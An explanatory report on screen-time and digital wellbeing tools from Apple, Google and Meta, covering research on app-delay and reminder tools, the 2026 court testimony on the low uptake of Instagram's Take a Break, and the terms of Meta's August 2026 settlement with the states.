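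The Wellspent group spent about 29 minutes less a day on their most problematic app than the control group. The trial was so small that the estimate is rough, and anything from 16 to 43 minutes would fit the data. The trial found no significant change in its main outcome, a questionnaire on compulsive social media use. It lasted three weeks, and the researchers' listed affiliations included the company that makes Wellspent. Still, it shows that reminders can have some effect without locking anyone out, at least for a while. An iPhone user who taps "Ignore Limit for Today" gets no more reminders until the next day, whereas Wellspent repeats its reminders, which may be why it had an effect.

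### Delays before an app opens

Another approach is to interrupt people before they start. An app called one sec makes them wait a few seconds whenever they try to open an app they have chosen, then asks whether they still want to. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. When one sec interrupted them, users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. By the end they were also trying 37% less often than in the first week. Together these changes reduced actual openings by 57%.

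The first result is fairly convincing, since people were given the option to back out and took it. The second is less convincing, because Grüning and colleagues compared users with their own first week, and people who install such an app have usually just decided to cut down. The number of openings also doesn't measure time spent, since someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time.

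The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the design works. The option to back out had the strongest effect on how many social media clips people watched. The delay also helped, but a message prompting people to think about what they were doing did not.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, followed 1,039 existing users of one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. Users tried to open their chosen apps less often over time. When they did try, they became more likely to go ahead, which the researchers took as a sign that they were opening apps more deliberately, though some may have got used to the delay. Use appeared to rise when people took a break from one sec and to fall again when they came back. The researchers recruited through a banner inside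 the app, so they missed everyone who had stopped using it.

The evidence on limits set by parents is observational. *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use* (2026) found that American adolescents whose parents restricted them most used their Android phones 79 minutes less a day than those whose parents restricted them least. Families that impose strict rules differ from others in many ways, and the study did not test Apple's or Google's controls in particular.

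### The removal of rival apps

Apple decides which apps iPhone owners can install, so it has power over the alternatives to Screen Time. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps. Apple replied that several of them used mobile device management, which employers use to control their staff's phones. This technology could give an app's maker access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history. Apple said its concern was security, not competition. Two of the developers, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission.

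The privacy concern was reasonable. Cipriani kept using Screen Time for years partly because other parental controls would have given a company full access to what his three children did on their phones. But in June 2019 Apple changed its rules to let parental-control apps use the technology, with restrictions on what they did with the data. Apple could have started with those restrictions, and it removed the apps soon after launching a competing product.

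Independent developers could not offer similar limits on iPhones, so Allcott and colleagues included only Android users in their 2020 experiment. Apple opened parts of Screen Time to other developers in 2021, and by 2023 Wellspent could interrupt social media use on an iPhone.

Parents who relied on Apple's Screen Time had to put up with its faults. In TechRadar's *I'm a big Screen Time user* (2026), Cipriani says his son's phone had recorded between four and 16 hours in the Settings app. The boy had been changing the phone's date and time, which reset his Screen Time limits. Over the years, Screen Time had also switched off at random or stopped working for days after a software update. Cipriani once spent months accusing his son of getting round the limits, until Apple released a fix for the fault that was actually responsible. This is one family's experience, but a parent who doesn't check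 may not notice such failures, and a child has good reason not to mention them.

### The 2026 revisions

Apple redesigned Screen Time in 2026, mainly for parents. Apple (2026) announced a simpler view of a child's use, with controls to pause the device or give the child more time with a tap. New Time Allowances let parents set daily limits for categories such as games and social media, and Schedules control which apps a child can open at different times of day. Apple suggests limits based on the child's age, and parents can change them. BGR's *With iOS 27, Apple Wants To Prove That An iPhone Is The* reports a recommended maximum of three hours a day. Apple's investors had proposed something close to this in their 2018 letter.

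Apple released the changes in iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Adds New Parental Controls* (2026). The new Screen Time works only if every device in a family's sharing group runs that year's software (9to5Mac, 2026), so one old iPad can keep a family from using it.

Google's main change, Pause Point, was for adults. Google announced it in May 2026, and admitted in *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* that app timers can be "easy to snooze". Pause Point makes people wait 10 seconds when they open an app they have marked as distracting, and shows the question "Why am I here?" During the wait they can do a breathing exercise, look at favourite photos, set a timer or go to another app, such as an audiobook. People have to restart the phone to turn the feature off.

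Pause Point is similar to one sec, whose standard delay is six seconds, so studies of that app are the best available guide to what Pause Point might do. They suggest that the wait and the offer of something else to open will matter more than the question. Cipriani found that Pause Point worked for him where time limits had failed, and he wants Apple to copy it. The restart may help people who, like him, switch off their time limits.

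Pause Point is opt-in. Android Authority reported in August that it worked only on Google's new Pixel 11 phones (*Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms*, 2026). A later update to Android 17 brought it to other Pixels. On 16 October, Schenck (2026) confirmed in *Google's latest anti-doomscrolling tool is shedding its Pixel exclusivity* that it also ran on a OnePlus 13R with a test version of OnePlus's software, though Google's support page still listed only the Pixel 11.

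## Were the changes cosmetic, and what did the 2026 court evidence show?

The 2018 tools did nothing until people found them and turned them on. Testimony in 2026 showed that fewer than 2% of teenagers used Take a Break, a reminder that Instagram added in 2021. Staff proposed turning it on by default for younger teenagers, but Meta refused because doing so would probably lower its usage metrics. Meta changed the setting in 2024, after dozens of states had sued it, and in August 2026 it agreed to default time limits that a court can enforce.

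### The charge of co-option

In January 2018, before there were any tools to criticise, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate* (2018) that Facebook had "co-opted" Harris's thesis. He thought Zuckerberg and Harris meant different things by "time well spent". Zuckerberg meant that independent research would find people valued their time on Facebook and felt better afterwards. Harris wanted companies to look at what they contributed to people's lives instead of counting comments and shares.

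Joe Edelman, who says he coined the phrase with Harris, published two essays that month on what Facebook would have to do. He wanted designers to start from users' own values. Someone who values honesty, for example, may find it harder to be honest on Instagram if honest posts get fewer likes. Edelman warned that designing this way would require "profound changes to how software gets made". Newton noted that on the day one of the essays came out, Facebook introduced a feature for watching videos together and commenting on them.

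When Facebook and Instagram released their dashboards in August, Quartz called such measures "a few cosmetic design changes" that won the companies credit without addressing the underlying problem. Harris saw that problem as advertising. In a speech in San Francisco the day the tools were announced, he did not acknowledge them.

In *Time Well Spent*, Jorge, Amaral and de Matos Alves (2022) made the related complaint that the companies had made users responsible for solving the problem. They examined the screens of seven tools, including Screen Time, Digital Wellbeing and the Facebook and Instagram dashboards, and 21 pieces of company publicity. All but one of the tools came preinstalled, but users had to switch them on. Ignoring a tool's prompts was almost as easy as using it. The publicity avoided the word "addiction", which would have drawn attention to the companies' part in the problem.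 Google wrote of "temptations" instead, and Microsoft of "distracting content". The study covered only design and wording, so it could not show how many people used the tools or whether the tools helped.

The writers Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel thought the campaign itself was partly at fault. In their 2018 essay *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, they argued that Harris and his allies treated a political problem as a health problem that better design could cure. This approach left out who owns the technology and profits from it, so company leaders could adopt the campaign's language without giving up any power.

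Tarnoff and Weigel argued that Facebook might even gain from the changes. Facebook keeps a score, called "coefficient", of how close any two users are, and a message between them raises the score more than a like does. Facebook uses the score to help choose which posts to show and to aim advertisements at the close friends of people who already like a product. Time spent talking to friends could therefore be worth more to Facebook than time spent on viral videos. Tarnoff and Weigel compared this to factory owners in 19th-century England, who could not keep lengthening the working day and so found ways to get more out of each hour.

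Zuckerberg had told investors much the same about the value of an hour with friends, so this part of their argument is well supported. They were less fair to Harris, who had asked for an end to the dependence on advertising, though not for the measures they wanted, which included antitrust action and publicly owned alternatives. Their criticism applies more to the ideas the companies took from the campaign than to the campaign itself.

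### The case for the defence

By 2019 Newton gave the campaign more credit, calling it "an outsized success" in *The leader of the Time Well Spent movement has a new crusade*. Others had asked for similar tools, but he believed the phrase "Time Well Spent" had sped things up by giving product managers a shorthand for the idea. Six months after he had predicted a great debate, Apple, Google and Facebook had all released features, and he considered the debate "effectively over". This is a weak test of success, since a company could pass it by releasing a tool that nobody used.

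Newton also quoted an unnamed executive at one of the big platforms, who had told Wired that "Tristan sees humans as pawns incapable of managing their own lives". The executive joked that Harris would accuse a restaurant of adding flavour to a dish to make him come back. If the executive was right, optional tools are enough, because anyone who wants to cut down will use them. Harris had asked for better defaults because he disagreed.

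### How many teenagers used Take a Break

Take a Break prompts people to pause for 10 minutes after they have used Instagram continuously for a set time. In 2021 Mosseri wrote on Meta's website that, in early results, more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders were keeping them on.

George Volichenko, a data scientist, joined Instagram's well-being team in April 2022, and one of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the feature. He testified under subpoena in August 2026 in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were suing Meta. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial was about whether Meta had misrepresented how addictive its features were, so Meta's published statements about its safety tools mattered as much as how well the tools worked.

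Two articles, The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* and The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, give these figures for uptake:

- Internal documents put the share of teenagers who used Take a Break at 1.8%.
- Volichenko testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's tools against excessive use. A later review also found 0.2%.
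- His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned on Take a Break and then took the break.

The first figure is about nine times the second, and press reports from the trial do not explain why. The first figure may cover a longer period, or include people who turned the reminder on but never stopped when it appeared. All three figures are tiny and compatible with the 90% that Mosseri published.

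At the highest of these rates, 18 out of 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on. If more than 90% of those 18 keep it, at least 17 still have it, while the other 982 never turned it on. Mosseri's figure described only the 18, but a parent reading it could easily have thought the tool was helping teenagers in general. Keeping the reminder on also takes no effort, and someone who swipes it away every time still counts as having kept it.

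Mosseri told the court that the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low uptake to parents or the public.

Low uptake could mean that teenagers did not want the reminder, as the unnamed executive would presumably say. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because most participants who were offered limits chose ones that restricted them. They were adult volunteers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people who would never look for a limit will use one if offered.

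### Why Meta left it off

Volichenko's team argued for turning Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval, according to the Associated Press report *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, referring to Meta's measures of use. He described a lot of fear inside Instagram that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines, which several levels of leadership would then have to explain to the people above them.

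Meta's decision not to make the reminder the default, and to keep a version that hardly anyone used, is the best evidence for the charge that the tools were cosmetic. The people who refused the default must have thought that it might work, because a reminder that changed nothing would not have threatened the metrics.

When Volichenko raised the low uptake, he was told not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits. His manager told him to announce the findings as improvements to the tool. Jurors also saw a document about how the company responds to regulators, which included the line "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he did not remember whether he had written it.

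Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that he compared it to an airbag that works only if the driver switches it on before each trip, and said users could dismiss the reminder with a tap. He also testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on the products depended mostly on the number of users and how long they stayed. Béjar's second stint at the company ended in 2021, the year the feature came out. His verdict is therefore an expert's opinion of the design, whereas Volichenko was describing a decision about his own team's proposal.

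He was still only one former employee, and he had left because he felt the company did not share his values. The case ended before the jury could weigh his account against Meta's.

### Meta's replies and Teen Accounts

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that two in 1,000 still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. At that rate, 200,000 teenagers using the tools would mean that Instagram had 100 million teenage users each week, and that 99.8 million of them did not use the tools.

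Stekloff then asked whether the team's communication about the feature had been a sham. "No, it was accurate," replied Volichenko, who was the states' own witness. He said that the team had reached its goal, but that he had not thought the goal ambitious enough. His testimony answers the charge that Meta lied about the tool, though an accurate figure can still mislead people who do not know what share of users it covers.

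Stekloff also established that Take a Break would never appear for a teenager who opens Instagram many times a day for short visits. This was a fair point about the uptake figures, but it was awkward for Meta because Instagram had cited Take a Break in 2022 when it removed the low daily limits that would have applied to short visits.

Meta's strongest reply was that it had since changed the default settings for teenagers. In 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which automatically put under-18s on protective settings, including Take a Break and a tool aimed at late-night use. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to turn these off. In 2025 Meta said that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds kept the default restrictions.

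The 97% is 970 teenagers in every 1,000, compared with at most 18 when they had to turn on the reminder themselves. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 97% covers the whole set of restrictions, which these teenagers could not remove on their own. The comparison does show how many more people a default can reach, but neither the 97% nor the 90% from 2021 measures whether anyone takes the breaks or spends less time in the app.

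Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, stressed that Take a Break became the default in late 2024, after the states sued in 2023. Mosseri objected that Slothouber was focusing on one feature among many that Instagram had launched and tried to improve. The order of events does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change. But Meta had known about the low uptake for well over a year by then, and it had already rejected the remedy it later adopted.

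### The August 2026 settlement

Meta settled on 26 August, the day Mosseri was due back on the stand. Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made a separate deal. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The new limits are legally binding, whereas Meta had always been free to weaken Teen Accounts, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out.

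Meta (2026) set out the main terms for under-18s:

- A default limit of two hours a day applies to Facebook and Instagram combined, and teenagers can turn it off only with a parent's permission. Time on any second account that Meta detects counts towards it.
- By default, teenagers cannot use the apps between midnight and 6am.
- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
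- Notifications are silent by default from 8am to 3pm, apart from direct messages and alerts about safety or security.
- Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations and can turn off autoplay. Parents can make either choice for them.

Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the night block, so a teenager who has run out of time can still talk to friends.

The prompts based on the day's total fix the weakness Stekloff pointed out, because short visits now add up. The two-hour limit will probably affect only heavy users. Meta's 2022 projection for the average Instagram user was well under an hour a day, although teenagers may spend more, and time on Facebook also counts toward the limit.

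Some terms become stricter if rival companies adopt similar ones:

| Term | At first | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour for each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Length of these two commitments | Five years | 10 years |

The stricter daily limit would halve the allowance of a teenager who uses only Instagram but would make no difference to one who spends an hour on each app.

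Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another". Harris had made a similar argument to British MPs. ComplexDiscovery found that the agreement also requires Snap to adopt the limits. Meta has a financial interest in the outcome too. It put the total cost at about $18 billion over 10 years, but it owes $5.3 billion of that only if TikTok and YouTube adopt limits and make matching payments. Platformer mocked Meta for presenting a deal it had signed "under extreme pressure" as moral leadership.

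Teenagers were to get the account protections over four to six months, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). The rollout would therefore finish by late February 2027. Massachusetts, which had sued separately, still had to ask its own court to approve the deal.

### Criticism of the settlement

Much of the criticism repeated the complaints of 2018. The privacy group EPIC argued that the deal left Meta free to collect data on people's behaviour and use it to keep them in the app. Its *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) called the non-personalised feed the most significant tool against compulsive use, and objected that teenagers would have to opt in to it. EPIC also thought many of the terms overlapped with what Meta already claimed to offer through Teen Accounts, though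 it saw value in making them enforceable. It wanted platforms to shape each user's feed only by the preferences that user had expressed, unless the user was an adult who opted in to more.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University raised the same objection about the opt-in feed in Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026), saying that few people change their default settings. She did not think a chronological feed was the best alternative either, because users dislike it and it may do little for their autonomy. She wanted people to be able to choose the topics and accounts their feeds draw on. That is closer than any time limit to Harris's original question of what people want from their time.

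Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argued that Meta had avoided a drastic redesign and pushed much of the burden onto parents. Jorge and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the 2018 tools, which they said put the burden on users. Unlike those tools, which set no limit unless the user did, the new limit stays in place if a parent does nothing.

Some of Meta's long-standing opponents were pleased. Josh Golin of Fairplay, who had dismissed Zuckerberg's testimony in February, called the terms the most significant yet won from Meta and singled out the protection of teenagers' sleep. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won in court, but his examples concerned sexualised chatbots and adults who target children rather than time spent on Meta's apps.

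All the limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jackson that checking ages would force Meta to collect much more data on all its users. The checks will also miss some teenagers, who would then have no default limits. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta's own methods may mistake up to 7% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults in the first year, not counting teenagers who deliberately get around the check.
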